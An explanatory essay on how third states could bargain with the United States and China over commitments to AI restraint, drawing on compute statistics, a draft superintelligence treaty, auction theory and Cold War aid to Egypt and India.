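# How third states use US–China rivalry to bargain over AI restraint

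## Two AI powers and the states that would be asked to hold back

AI restraint is a state's commitment not to build, host or spread artificial intelligence above an agreed limit. For now it exists in proposals from researchers who fear that more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe. The proposals begin with the United States and China, whose companies train almost all of the most capable systems. A limit that bound only those two would leave every other country free to carry on, or to take in developers escaping it. Third states, meaning all the others, would therefore have to agree as well, and a state whose agreement others need can ask for something in return. It may be able to ask for more while the two powers compete to win it over, or to turn both down. Governments have bargained from this position before, over aid, reactors and mobile networks.

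### Where frontier AI comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system with a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model performs well on a very large body of data. The size of a training run is the number of elementary calculations it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). These calculations need compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI. Analysts usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", after a processor from the US company Nvidia.

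Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) gives a similar US share of electrical capacity, at 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts (67%) in data centres identifiable as AI-oriented in 2024, and projects 73% for 2030.

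Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a country may host a large data centre without owning the compute in it or having much say over what runs there.

Money explains much of the concentration. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares the more than $700 billion that five US companies plan to spend in 2026 with the European Union's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI computing sites, backed by at most €10 billion of public money. South Korea does better than its budget would suggest. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, though the ministry funds the Korean developers and so has some interest in the count. When models are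 weighted by training compute, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total for frontier models, according to a chart that the commentator Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's database, with data to August 2026.

Analysts disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models on a single scale of ability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI puts the average Chinese delay at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The 2026 AI Index reports that the gap has "effectively closed". The best US model led by 2.7% in March 2026, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 (Business Today, 2026). These findings are closer than they seem, because a developer that is a few percent behind on a score can still need months to catch up, but they conflict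 on whether a Chinese model has ever led. The disagreement hardly matters to a third state, which can get a model close to the best from either country in both cases.

A Chinese company can let the whole world copy its model at almost no cost, but China cannot make enough chips to fill the world's data centres. Epoch expects Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

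The copying works through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No one can take back a model once it has been downloaded, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's servers and access to it can end overnight. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the controls ended. States that rely on open weights give up some quality in return for access that no one can revoke. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Individual releases come closer. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the Chinese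 open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked third on one independent index a day after its announcement in July.

### What a third state would have to accept

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) shows in detail what restraint could involve. It is a draft agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. Their draft does not represent any government's position, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

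Their case for including third states rests on how soon others could catch up. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next closest actor would catch up within a couple of years if both powers stopped. These are rough guesses, but the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, so after three such years the same result would take one twenty-seventh as much. Countries that cannot afford to build frontier systems now could therefore later afford to build systems as capable as today's best.

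Each party would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP by itself or anyone in its jurisdiction, so it could not host such runs for a foreign developer who had left a stricter country. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would have to report the plan, open the code and data to review, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. Parties would also have to suppress some research, mainly on more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

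The upper limit lies well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By the draft's arithmetic, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in under twelve days, and those chips would cost about $30 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Japan's Noetra project, which according to Brookings plans a cluster of about 27,500 newer Nvidia chips for industrial and robotic models, could reach the limit in less than a day. Very few states can train at the frontier, but far more could exceed the limit, so they would be giving up something they can do.

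The reporting threshold is lower still. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025, and roughly a millionth of the world's stock) would have to be in a declared facility. Each party would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for approval.

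Trade figures may explain why the drafters want this from states with no frontier developer. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the gap is not proof. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling by all routes through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, around a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

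Inspectors, cameras and power meters would then continuously monitor what the declared chips were doing. If the coalition's technical body found the monitoring inadequate for any chips, their owner would have to switch them off. If credible information suggested there was a hidden site, the host state would have to open it within 24 hours of a request for a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year.

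Decisions would rest with an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Only the council can adopt amendments, though other parties may recommend them, attend a review conference every three years, and join the council's debates if invited. The commentary allows for further members with "specific leverage over AI development" and leaves their selection to negotiation, so a strong third state could hold out for a seat. Under the consensus rule, a challenge inspection needs both members' approval, so either power could shield a friendly state from one.

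The terms of trade separate members from outsiders most sharply.

| Under the draft of Scher and colleagues | A third state that joins | A third state that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Buying equipment to make AI chips | Case by case, with the consent of both council members | Presumption of denial |
| Buying other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with the coalition's authorisation |
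| Using AI | May run existing models in monitored data centres | May rent monitored chips in member states, unless members close that route |

A non-member that worked towards superintelligence would also face economic sanctions and, as a last resort, what the draft calls protective actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on the facilities. Members that broke the rules would face the same measures, and every party would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike.

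By comparison, the inducements for accepting restraint are thin. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible benefits, but no article guarantees money, protection or a transfer of technology. The council members would pay the regular budget, so other states would not have to contribute to it. A joining state would mainly receive permission to keep buying and using chips under supervision. The commentary presents this as a positive incentive, which it is for a state that expects the coalition to form anyway. But it is a loss compared with today, when many governments can buy chips without admitting foreign inspectors.

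A state also could not easily sign first and bargain later, because withdrawal takes 12 months' notice. During that time the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them, and it remains exposed to protective actions after it leaves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months instead, arguing that signatories might need to react to an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Under either notice period, a third state has the most leverage before it signs.

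### A higher price, or a refusal

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition of the two powers to attract nearly all other states through influence and a growing fear of AI, with sanctions where those fail. Finke considers a less hopeful case in which the NATO members and China sign, but some states with weaker but not negligible capabilities stay outside and come under pressure to follow. In both cases, Washington and Beijing cooperate. The presumption of denial in the table depends on this cooperation, because a state that cannot buy chips from one power suffers less if the other will sell them. In 2026, however, the two are courting other governments separately, the United States through Pax Silica, a grouping on AI supply chains, and China through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began work in July.

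Such competition might let a third state sign on better terms, with more chips, money, votes or protection than it would have received if only one power had sought its consent. It might also let the state refuse for good, because one power replaces what the other withholds or helps shield it from punishment. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other, since a government can have enough leverage to bargain but be too vulnerable to refuse, and another can refuse without either power having improved its offer.

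A state plays the two powers off against each other when it uses one power's offer, or the prospect of it, to get better terms from the other. It hedges when it keeps ties with both to limit the damage if either fails or turns hostile, which does not necessarily get it better terms. Dealing with both powers does not show that a state has gained either advantage.

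## How two competing suppliers change what a third state can charge

A government that plays two powers off against each other is running something close to an auction. It controls a decision both powers care about, such as whose bases to host, whose mobile network to install or how to vote at the United Nations, and each power can offer something in return for the decision it prefers. Economists modeled this kind of bargaining in the 1980s for construction contracts and bribes, and political scientists have since written related models of foreign aid and nuclear weapons. These models are harder to apply to AI restraint because the two powers may not want opposite things.

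### The price of taking sides

Suppose first that the state is selling its alignment. Taking a side has drawbacks, perhaps lost trade with the other power or a quarrel at home, and the state has no reason to accept an offer that doesn't make up for them. How much more it can demand depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it turns the offer down. If only one power makes an offer, the state's best alternative is to stay neutral, but if both do, it can take the second power's money instead. That power will keep raising its offer until winning the state is no longer worth the expense.

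In a hypothetical example, alignment with either power costs the state 2, and power A would pay up to 10 for it and power B up to 7. If A offers 5, B can offer 6, and the bidding continues until B drops out at 7. A wins by paying about 7 and has no reason to pay more, because no rival bidder is left. The state ends up about 5 better off after its cost.

The state's income thus depends on the losing power's limit. If A's limit rose from 10 to 20, the state would still get about 7. If B's rose from 7 to 9, the state would get about 9 and still side with A. Each power's limit is what it would gain from having the state on its own side instead of its rival's. A power may therefore bid a good deal for a state that is of little use to it but would be useful to its rival.

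Under joint dealing, the two powers agree not to outbid each other, so the 7 is no longer available. A can offer 2, and the state has no better alternative. This assumes that A can make a final offer and refuse to haggle. A stubborn state might still get more, since its alignment is worth more than 2 to A, but it would have to hold out without a competing offer from B.

*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston 1986) analyses a more general version. Each bidder knows what the decision-maker's possible actions are worth to the others, and all bidders simultaneously name a payment for every action. The decision-maker picks the action that leaves it best off, and the bidders pay what they promised for that action. In a companion paper, also from 1986, Bernheim and Whinston use the term "intrinsic common agency" for cases in which someone naturally holds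 the right to decide and others try to influence the decision, which describes a sovereign state well.

Such an auction can end in many ways, but only some outcomes are stable once the bidders can talk to each other. In those outcomes, if there are two bidders and the decision-maker has no preference of its own, its income equals the sum of what each bidder's favourite action is worth to that bidder, minus the most that any single action is worth to both bidders combined. In the illustration, leaving out the cost because it is the same on either side, this gives 10 + 7 − 10 = 7. Bernheim and Whinston conclude that the decision-maker earns more as the conflict between the bidders grows.

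Their opening example suggests why hedging may pay badly. A seller has an object in two parts. One bidder values the whole at 8 and the other at 7, and each values a different part at 6. If both bid only for the whole, the seller gets 7. If they also make serious bids for the parts, the stable outcome gives each bidder its preferred part. The first bidder pays 1, which is what the second loses by getting its part (6) instead of the whole (7). The second pays 2, because the first gets 6 instead of 8. The seller's income falls from 7 to 3.

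When a state buys one power's fighter jets and the other's telephone exchanges, both powers may get what they most wanted without having to outbid each other. A demand for exclusivity, under which a state that takes one power's offer must decline the other's, restricts the state, but it can also help the state get more in return because the powers must compete again. The state gains from this only if it is willing to choose between them.

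Many governments would rather not choose between the two powers. *Economics for the Global Economic Order* (2023) objects to the question "Which side will you choose?" because it reduces a country's interests to alignment. The paper treats third nations as the demand side of a market in which great powers supply alternative forms of world order. On that view, a state could sensibly prefer an income of 3 and working relations with both powers to an income of 7 and one of them as an enemy. A low income from the two powers would not mean that its hedging had failed.

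The auction models also treat the seller as one person, whereas a leader can sell a concession that burdens the whole country. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2007), in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, assume that leaders want to maximise their time in office. Two groups constrain them: the selectorate, who have a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, whose support the leader needs to stay. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, find that a leader's willingness to trade a concession for aid depends on how easily the leader can repay supporters for it. A handful of generals is presumably cheaper to repay than an electorate. The floor of 2 in the illustration therefore reflects the concession's burden on the leader, and the burden on the country may be much greater. In their model, aid benefits the leaders of both donor and recipient and harms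 the recipient's citizens. A second donor would improve the leader's terms, but that alone would not pass the gain on to citizens.

### Restraint, which both powers may want

The United States and China necessarily compete for a third state's allegiance, since it cannot side with each against the other, but they need not compete over its restraint. One may want the state to go without a dangerous AI capability, while the other may want the same, not care, or be glad to sell it that capability.

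In the second half of the illustration, restraint is worth 10 to A, and the state cannot build the capability without a supplier.

| What B does | What the state gets if it turns A down | What A has to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to supply, as A does | 0 | 0 | The state goes without, and nobody pays it |
| Supplies a capability worth 4 to the state | 4 | 4 | Restraint |
| Supplies it and adds 5 in aid | 9 | 9 | Restraint, at more than twice the price |
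| Supplies it and adds 7 in aid | 11 | 11, above its limit of 10 | Refusal |

A's interest in restraint is the same in every row, so the price depends on whether B is willing to supply the capability and on what terms. If neither power supplies it, the state gives up nothing by promising restraint and can charge nothing for the promise, however much A would pay. If B sold the capability for 4, exactly what it is worth to the state, the outside option would fall back to zero. If B instead supplied the capability with aid, a little over 6 in aid would be enough to make the state refuse A's offer, rather than the full 7, because the capability is worth 4 to the state and A will pay at most 10.

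The menu auction formula gives the same result even if the powers have no secret agreement. If restraint is worth 10 to A and 3 to B, and the alternative is worth nothing to either, both prefer restraint and the state's income is 10 + 3 − 13 = 0. If restraint caused the state a loss, the powers would have to pay it only enough to cover that loss.

Even a state that can build nuclear weapons by itself must bear the cost of building them, which lowers the price it can charge for restraint. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models the nuclear powers as a single buyer of restraint from pairs of local rivals. Let z be what a state would gain over its rival by being the only one of the two with nuclear weapons, c the cost of building them, and d the harm from sanctions if it refuses to sign. The buyer must pay the state at least z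 − c − d. If z is 9, c is 5 and there are no sanctions, the minimum payment is 4.

Verdier's model leaves out rivalry among the nuclear powers, so nobody in it helps a state to build. If the model included that rivalry, a friendly supplier that cut the cost of building from 5 to 1 would raise the price of restraint from 4 to 8 without offering the state any money. For a state that cannot build at all, the cost of building, c, is in effect higher than z, so the price of restraint is zero until a supplier helps the state.

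B may supply the technology to make a profit, to make trouble for A, or to win the third state's political alignment. The last motive can undo restraint even when both powers would prefer that the capability did not spread, because each fears losing friends to the other if it alone refuses to share.

Bernheim and Whinston also extend their model to bidders whose payments differ in efficiency, and find that those who can compensate the decision-maker at low cost have more influence. Open-weight AI models are unusually cheap for a power to give a third state, though the chips to run them are not.

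### When the powers refuse to outbid each other

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give the main account of how superpowers deal jointly with other states over restraint. Scholars had described the nonproliferation regime either as a grand bargain, which most states joined because they gained from it, or as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed. Coe and Vaynman's game-theoretic model combines the two. Widespread restraint is possible only if the superpowers collude to coerce some states, and they can sustain that coercion only if most other states comply willingly. Coe and Vaynman report that a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports their predictions.

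In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of responses to this and related work introduced by Maddux (2017), the political scientist Julia Macdonald explains that the superpowers colluded both to share the burden of enforcement and to stop either from exploiting the other. A power that punishes a state alone gives its rival the chance to step in as the state's protector. The historian Hal Brands adds that states forgo the bomb more readily if they expect the great powers to keep it from everyone else too. Joint dealing can therefore reduce what a state receives for restraint, both by removing the rival offer and by making restraint less risky. Because the state benefits from the lower risk, getting less under joint dealing does not have to mean that the powers have cheated it.

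Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' collusion to their experience with newly nuclear allies that became harder to manage, France for Washington and China for Moscow. Macdonald finds this convincing, but another reviewer, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, does not. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about Germany and to strategic parity, since both superpowers had reason to stabilise their contest once each could destroy the other.

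The two explanations of the nuclear case lead to different predictions about AI. On Coe and Vaynman's account, the United States and China would stop supplying others after seeing their own friends become unruly with the technology. On Nuti's, they would stop when each felt vulnerable to the other, whatever third states had done. Macdonald adds that the model is built for a world of two superpowers, and asks whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

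Agreements not to outbid are fragile. In the alignment illustration, joint dealing saves A about 5 and gives B nothing, since B would have lost the state anyway. B has a reason to take part only if A does the same for it elsewhere, for example by not bidding for a state that B wants more. Once A has lowered its offer to 2, B can offer 3 and win something worth 7 to it. When the bargaining is over restraint, B has less reason to outbid A to the extent that the spread of the capability would harm it, but it could still win a friend by doing so.

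Aid donors face a similar problem and seldom solve it well. Democracy Paradox's *Can Washington and China Cooperate in Foreign Aid?* (2023) uses the phrase "elusive collusion" for their tendency to cooperate less than observers expect. According to the post, most research treats this as either a collaboration problem or a coordination problem. In a collaboration problem, each donor gains by breaking the agreement, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. In a coordination problem, donors would keep an agreement but have trouble settling on one. A US–China pact on AI supplies could fail either way, because the two countries might cheat or might never agree on which systems to withhold.

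The Quincy Institute brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues for renewed cooperation and warns that great-power competition is eroding the nonproliferation regime that the powers' cooperation once supported. This warning fits the collusion model, in which third states can demand more in return for restraint as soon as one power stops enforcing it.

### What weakens the state's hand

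A will match B's offer only if it believes the state would accept that offer. Suppose the state would lose 8 instead of 2 by siding with B, because its army depends on A for spare parts. Even B's maximum offer of 7 would then leave the state worse off than staying neutral, so A could go back to offering 2. A threat to turn to B is also not credible if B can't make enough of the chips it is promising. Bidders in the menu auction know what every outcome is worth to their competitors, so nobody can bluff them. Real governments have to guess, so a state can exaggerate its other offer, but a power may also ignore a genuine one.

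The powers' own promises may also be doubtful. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026) models trade sanctions with three players: a country that imposes them, a target, and an unaligned bystander that both want on their side. The two rivals make offers at the same time, and the bystander accepts one or rejects both. The rival whose offer is accepted then decides whether to honour it. If it breaks the offer, all three act alone. A promise is credible only if the rival would not do better by breaking it, so a power that could achieve much of its aim without the bystander cannot credibly promise it much.

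Morgan and Xia apply the model to the sanctions on Russian oil that followed the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, treating China and India together as the bystander. In the outcome closest to the trade data, Russia buys the bystander's cooperation with a 17.5% discount. The observed change was roughly 19 percentage points.

The paper also calculates what would have happened if the sanctioning countries had competed for the bystander's support. For every target they could have achieved, their best strategy would have been to raise their bid but still lose. Russia would then have had to pay China and India more, which would have hurt Russia as sanctions would, while the sanctioning countries avoided the cost of imposing them. A rising offer is therefore poor evidence that the bidder wants to win, though the bystander benefits either way.

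The oil case does not show that rivalry itself raised the price, because in the model, a weak Western offer that the bystander rejected looks the same as no offer. Treating China and India as one buyer also removes any competition between them, and it puts China, one of today's two great powers, in the third state's place.

A state selling restraint must also be believed. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012) compares what happens when governments can and cannot verify each other's arming decisions. A power that wants to prevent proliferation is more willing to pay when it can inspect, and a state that keeps the other side guessing gains nothing from extortion that it could not also gain with inspections. The intrusive monitoring in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would burden a third state, but the state could also charge more for restraint that the buyer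 can verify.

States also compete with one another. If A needs one naval port on a coast and five countries could each provide it at a cost of 2, they will undercut each other until the price is close to 2. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2022) models two superpowers that move one after the other to attract small countries into rival clubs. The cost of producing what a club offers depends on which countries are willing to join, so how much a country can ask for depends partly on how well the club would manage without it.

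Restraint differs from a port because one country holding back does not make up for another building AI. Capable states therefore have less reason to undercut each other, and each can hold out for a higher payment. But a buyer that needs all of them has to pay more, and may decide to leave some out. Verdier points out that a uniform treaty has to offer every member enough to satisfy the one that would lose most by complying. If three states would lose 1, 4 and 9, a uniform treaty has to pay each of them 9, or 27 in total. Separate deals would cost 14, plus the trouble of negotiating each one. A uniform payment of 4 would bring in only two of the three states, at a total of 8.

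Verdier shows that the arrangement requiring the fewest resources combines a treaty, private deals and sanctions. The treaty alone satisfies states that would lose little by complying, and those that would lose somewhat more also receive something in private. The states that would lose the most stay outside and may face sanctions. A third state that would lose a great deal through restraint could therefore be punished when it had expected a better offer.

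When two powers both want restraint from a state that can build AI by itself, each would rather the other paid, so the state may not receive two offers. In the stable outcomes of the menu auction, this free-riding does not stop the purchase, but the theory leaves open who pays. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's examples, two bidders with similar interests have to pay a total of 3, and any split is possible. Governments that have to agree on a split may spend years waiting for each other, while the state receives nothing. They may also commit too much. *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid* models two interdependent donors and shows that taking account of each other's behavior can lead them to commit too much as well as too little.

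Punishment directly lowers the state's outside option. In the last row of the table, the state refuses because B's package is worth 11 and A's limit is 10. If A threatens sanctions that would take 3 from the state, refusal is worth only 8, and A can buy restraint for 8. The threat works only if B does not compensate the state for the loss, so rivalry weakens punishment as well as raising bids. Threats also hurt the power that makes them, which Verdier includes in the model. A power may decide against punishing a state that it needs for something else, as Brands notes of the United States and Pakistan's nuclear programme. Threats can also come late. Morgan and Xia note that Western officials appealed to India in early 2022 and that the United States threatened it with tariffs only after it had agreed to buy large amounts of Russian oil.

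A state may also refuse a deal because it expects a better one later. Bas and Coe model deals to stop a state from pursuing nuclear weapons, and find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, and the punishment for breaking it is immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a late offer will turn down an early one and continue its programme. Its refusal may look final when it is only waiting for better terms, and a rival supplier that speeds up the programme shortens the wait.

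## What non-aligned states obtained from the Cold War superpowers

Between the mid-1950s and the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both gave money, machinery and weapons to non-aligned states, which had joined neither superpower's alliance. Egypt and India, the best known of them, each took large projects from both. In return the superpowers mostly wanted alignment, such as votes at the United Nations, access to bases, or simply a assurance that the state would not join the other side. They seldom paid a state to forgo something, though a few bargains came close. The history of this aid is therefore good evidence on whether states can get more for taking sides when two powers compete, but weaker evidence on whether they can get more for restraint.

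### The dam at Aswan

Egypt's government wanted to build a high dam across the Nile at Aswan, which promised a third more farmland, protection from floods and power for industry. The Third World Centre for Water Management's *From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (2026) recounts how Egypt talked to Western governments and Soviet representatives at the same time. British and American officials assumed economic help would bring Egypt closer to them politically, while Egypt wanted the dam without giving up its neutrality.

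According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, the Soviet ambassador offered Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, technical and economic assistance, including help with the Aswan High Dam, on 21 May 1955. Nasser asked him about weapons in the same conversation. Despite pressure from his army, Nasser then spent the summer trying to get American arms on terms that would let him turn down the Soviet ones. In effect he was offering restraint, since he would forgo Soviet weapons if the United States helped him buy American ones. The two governments did not agree on the financing, and in September Egypt bought arms from Czechoslovakia, a member of the Soviet bloc.

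The sale made the Western governments hurry. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department*, the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, urged prompt action before the Russians could move to build and finance the dam. The American under secretary of state, Herbert Hoover Jr., reasoned the same way in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)*, a secret policy paper of 2 December 1955. He wrote that Egypt would probably accept Soviet help if the West gave none, so the West had to pay if it wanted to keep Soviet influence out.

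Hoover estimated that the dam would cost $1.1 billion over ten years and require about $500 million in foreign currency. The World Bank would lend $200 million. The United States and Britain would give another $200 million during construction, with Britain paying at least a fifth. They would contribute to the foreign-currency cost of the first stage, which he estimated at $31 million to $42 million. Egypt would provide the rest. JTA's *U.S. and Britain Offer Egypt $70,000,000 to Start Building of Dam* reported that the two governments offered an initial grant of $70 million later that month. Egypt was to award contracts by competitive bidding, concentrate its own resources on the dam and contain inflation.

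None of these conditions was openly political. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, November 14, 1955* (1955) records the British ambassador saying that his government would attach no political conditions. But the World Bank also wanted Egypt to take on no other foreign debt. Its president, Eugene Black, gave a financial reason in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, November 16, 1955* (1955), saying that Egypt could not service more than $200 million, so any other borrowing would reduce the loan. Whatever the motive, the condition worked much like a demand for exclusivity, because a government that borrowed from Moscow for weapons could lose Western money for its dam.

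Hoover's paper is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of a rival offer can produce a payment, since he was writing for colleagues and had no reason to exaggerate Egypt's bargaining position. The West might have taken an interest in the dam anyway, as Egypt had been negotiating with a consortium of British, French and German firms for about a year when Macmillan wrote. But the rivalry explains why the West hurried, and probably some of the grant money.

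The deal was still incomplete in July 1956. In a paper attached to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, July 11, 1956* (1956), the British embassy warned that Nasser might soon accept a Russian offer, but added that the British view of him had become less favourable since the winter. On 19 July the United States withdrew its support, and Britain followed. A week later Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, as Sorby (2016) recounts, and Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn. The Soviet Union later financed the dam.

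The prospect of a Soviet offer prompted a Western one in December 1955 but did not prevent its withdrawal seven months later. London and Washington were by then willing to pay less, because they no longer expected to get much from Nasser in return. A state can court one power so openly that the other decides it has nothing left to gain from making an offer.

American aid to Egypt continued after the withdrawal. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler 2025), a working paper on Cold War aid, notes that Washington gave more to try to increase its influence. Washington also helped pay to move the temples of Abu Simbel out of the way of the dam's reservoir.

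### Indian steel and the search for "free money"

In *The Price of Aid*, the historian David Engerman used Indian, American, Soviet and British archives to study how the superpowers competed in India. Brookings' *Aid wars* summarises his findings. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited India in 1955, Moscow agreed to support a steel plant at Bhilai, its first such project outside the communist bloc. India had asked Japan and West Germany first, and Western companies later supplied some of the plant's components. The Soviet announcement shocked the United States into increasing its own support for India.

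Moscow asked for little in exchange. According to *The Main Drivers of Soviet Foreign Policy Towards India, 1955–1991*, Khrushchev valued India for its standing in the world and had little interest in its military usefulness. In 1958 he rejected his navy's proposal to put up radio transmitters in southern India, because it might endanger the new friendship. India did give Moscow some diplomatic help, voting in 1956 against a UN resolution that called for free elections in Hungary and the withdrawal of Soviet forces.

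Congress cancelled American financing for another Indian steel plant, at Bokaro, while cutting back President Kennedy's aid plans, and the Soviet Union paid instead, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Development, dams and dilemmas* (2023). As with Egypt's Aswan dam, the project survived because Soviet funding replaced the American funding that had been withdrawn. By then, however, each country had only one offer left and could no longer use one offer to improve another.

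Individual officials did much of India's bargaining. The statistician P.C. Mahalanobis and the head of the atomic energy programme, Homi Bhabha, courted both superpowers at once, partly for their country's development and partly for their own ambitions. Bhabha hosted delegations from both Washington and Moscow in February 1960, and used his direct contacts to bypass the Planning Commission and the cabinet. In a review of Engerman's book, Nageswaran describes ministries that undercut one another and together weakened the Planning Commission. When several officials can each bargain separately with their country's goodwill, the country may receive more offers without getting better terms.

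India's foreign currency reserves also collapsed after the second five-year plan began in 1956, and it had to borrow from a group of lenders led by the United States and the World Bank. Nageswaran recounts that the officials who favoured Washington saw the shortage as an opportunity. They thought that if India tilted its foreign policy, it might get "free money", aid it could spend on imports in general instead of on one project. India asked the Kennedy administration for such aid in the early 1960s. American aid did move away from single projects, but the new kind came with conditions on family planning and on Indian criticism of the Vietnam War. Engerman finds that this aid gave the donor more leverage and helped ensure that very little technology reached India.

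The Polish economist Michal Kalecki compared India to a clever calf that suckles from two cows. Engerman thinks India tried to be one, but that the attempt did the country serious harm and improved its economy little. He also blames aid for a decline in India's political institutions. Nageswaran accepts that aid strained India's sovereignty but puts more blame on older flaws in the Indian state.

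Some of this aid cost the donors little. American food aid to India often came from surplus harvests, and Meyer and Wesseler report that historians see overproduction of weapons as a main driver of Soviet aid. Bernheim and Whinston's reasoning about bidders who can pay at little cost to themselves applies to both cases, so the market value of the grain or the aircraft overstates what either superpower was willing to sacrifice for India.

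### Conditions that recipients refused

The United States had trouble getting anything specific in return for its aid. In its first large food deal with independent India, during the famine of 1951, it initially tried to tie the grain to Indian sales of strategic minerals such as manganese. According to Steele's *The Politics Of Anglo-American Aid To Nonaligned India, 1962*, Indians took offence at such haggling by a rich and well-fed country. India eventually paid in rupees, but the episode harmed relations.

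Kennedy tried to be subtler. When he approved money for the Volta River dam in Ghana in 1961, he asked the country's leader, Kwame Nkrumah, for more moderate rhetoric and "true" non-alignment. That year he also wrote to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, about how hard it was to get aid through Congress, and hoped Nehru would help keep American opinion friendly. Most non-aligned leaders could not accept such terms without damaging their nationalist credentials at home, so they kept denouncing American imperialism while taking American aid.

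Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, used aid more openly as a bargaining chip. According to Devpolicy Blog's summary, the historian Robert Rakove concludes in *Kennedy, Johnson, and the Nonaligned World* that the tactic had backfired everywhere by 1965. It mostly failed with Egypt. In India it caused deep resentment among the elite and arguably pushed the country closer to Moscow. In 1964 Johnson cut aid to Indonesia, whose president, Sukarno, was attacking neighbouring Malaysia, but the attacks continued.

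These refusals fit the argument that a rival supplier weakens punishment, but they had drawbacks. A second supplier protects a state from the first one's demands only while both are still selling. Indonesia lost the aid, and a political upheaval in Jakarta in 1965 moved it away from Moscow as well. India became more dependent on one source of arms. After the United States cut off military support during the 1965 war between India and Pakistan, military equipment came to dominate what India took from the Soviet Union. Later, as Soviet technology fell further behind American technology, that dependence put India at a disadvantage.

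A superpower's threats worked better against states that could not easily turn to its rival. Peru's government, which took office in a left-wing coup in 1968, tried to expropriate an American-owned oil company. The United States threatened to suspend trade in sugar, and the two sides compromised, as Meyer and Wesseler recount. The United States dominated trade in Latin America, and neither superpower gave much aid there. Cuba, the main exception, survived an American trade ban with the Soviet Union as its ally.

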